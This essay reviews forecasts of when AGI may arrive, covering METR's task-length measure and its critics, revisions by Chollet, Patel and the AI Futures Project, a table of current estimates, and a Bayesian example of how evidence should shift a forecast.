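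Sceptics have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress to be too slow, as Karpathy did when he predicted that agents would take a decade. Chollet made a smaller mistake in December 2024, when he explained how he thought o3 worked. In a passage quoted in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he wrote that such a system relies on reasoning examples written and labelled by people, and can't learn by itself as a game-playing program does. But reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs only a program that marks the final answer.

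Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has one of the better records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" and finds it basically right about the first four years, which included the rise of chatbots. Some of his errors were in the slow direction. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that hadn't arrived by the time of the review. (The reviewer had worked on Kokotajlo's next forecast, so he wasn't a neutral judge.)

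### What task length can and can't predict

Many forecasts extend METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. It rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in almost three years, doubling about every five months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. METR had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026), and within weeks it called the larger set "nearly saturated". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. As of October, METR had logged no update since May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

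A horizon of 12 hours also doesn't mean that a model can do any 12-hour job. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. Their lengths are the times they take skilled people who are new to the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar. At 80%, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon drops from about 16 hours to 4.

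In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with records that OpenAI and Google have published of their staff's use of AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trend predicts tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap is expected, because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers.

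A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks AI can complete also doubled every five months, forecasts based on the benchmark would be about two years early, which is a modest correction. Naam argues from OpenAI's June to October figures that this length is growing much more slowly. Those figures cover only a few months, and his 16 minutes includes an adjustment for vague or impossible requests. But if the slower growth continues, the error in forecasts that extend METR's line will grow every month.

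### Current estimates

The survey that sceptics cite most often is the March 2025 one from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of its 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is an opinion about the method, not about when AGI will arrive. It is also unclear whether today's reasoning models count as scaled-up versions of the approaches of early 2025.

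Chollet still thinks that scaling language models won't produce AGI, but in August 2025 he cut his AGI estimate from ten years to five because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them (eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years*). Patel has shortened his timeline more. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a person's taxes from start to finish by 2028 and learn on the job as well as a white-collar worker by 2032 (summary of Patel 2025, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*). That December he put AGI a decade or two away. By October 2026 he thought that AI would match people in every cognitive domain in "a couple years", though The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a slightly later date from his newest essay.

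The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, has revised its forecast twice. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI reaching superintelligence by early 2028. In January 2026 the group moved that to 2034 and put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s (HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*). In November it moved its forecast for an AI that could take over AI research back to 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that occurred only about a 4% chance.

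The main reason for the November change was a METR study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes the study's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities had recently advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because the study draws on unreleased models and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who think higher spending explains much of the gain. The forecast is fragile even if the study is right, because it moved by three years mainly on the basis of one partly secret report.

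Other recent forecasts come from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind (Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*), Marcus (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*) and the blog Astral Codex Ten (*My AI Opinions*). The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a panel of experts for their forecasts in spring 2026.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would have to exist | When |
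|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | November 2026 | An AI that can take over AI research | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures | November 2026 | An AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, which he defined in January as having every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
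| Chollet | August 2025 | AGI, which he thinks we lack while people can solve problems that AI can't | About 2030 |
| Marcus | June 2026 | AGI by Hassabis's definition | Not this decade |
| Astral Codex Ten | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

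Different definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. Patel's standard is higher than Astral Codex Ten's, yet his date is earlier. Marcus and Hassabis share a definition that includes inventing something like general relativity, and they still disagree. AI Futures also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, though several companies now say they want to.

### How much one result should change a forecast

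An invented example shows how evidence about the method should affect a date. Call the sceptic's view "coverage only", meaning that models succeed only at tasks close to their training. Suppose you give it a 50% chance. A model then masters a set of unfamiliar games. You had thought this 20% likely if coverage only is true and 60% likely if its rival is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of coverage only is

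$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.6}=0.25$$

If the sceptic had said in advance that the developer would probably train on thousands of similar games, success would have been 60% likely on both views, and the result would have left the probability at 50%. But the sceptic would also have given up the possible gain from a failure. With the original 20%, a failure would have raised the probability of coverage to 67%, whereas with 60% on both views it would have changed nothing. A sceptic who adopts the 60% only after the success avoids a loss without ever having given up that possible gain.

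If AGI by 2030 has a 10% chance under coverage only and a 50% chance under its rival, even the larger change raises your overall estimate only from 30% to 40%. Much of the uncertainty about the date would remain even if you knew which view was right, because the sceptic doesn't know when a new method will come along and the optimist doesn't know how much more training the present one needs.

### Why one danger can come long before general ability

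An AI is general only once it has every ability that generality requires, while a particular danger needs only some of those abilities. If generality requires ten abilities, and each independently has a 70% chance of reaching the required level by 2030, the chance that all ten will is about 3%. For a danger that needs only two of them, the chance that both will is 49%. Models' abilities tend to improve together, so the real difference is probably smaller, but it would disappear only if all ten abilities arrived at the same time.

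Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that he saw a 90% chance of AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He said that even if models failed to generalize that far, they would still manage tasks whose results a computer can verify. Many cyberattacks are tasks of that kind. In December 2026 three US government bodies issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, connects this with AI's growing abilities, though he was still waiting for the details.

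Slow adoption won't necessarily delay such dangers either. Astral Codex Ten gives only even odds that AI will do half of knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of knowledge jobs, because companies have to reorganize and regulators may object. But an attacker can start using a new model the day it becomes available.
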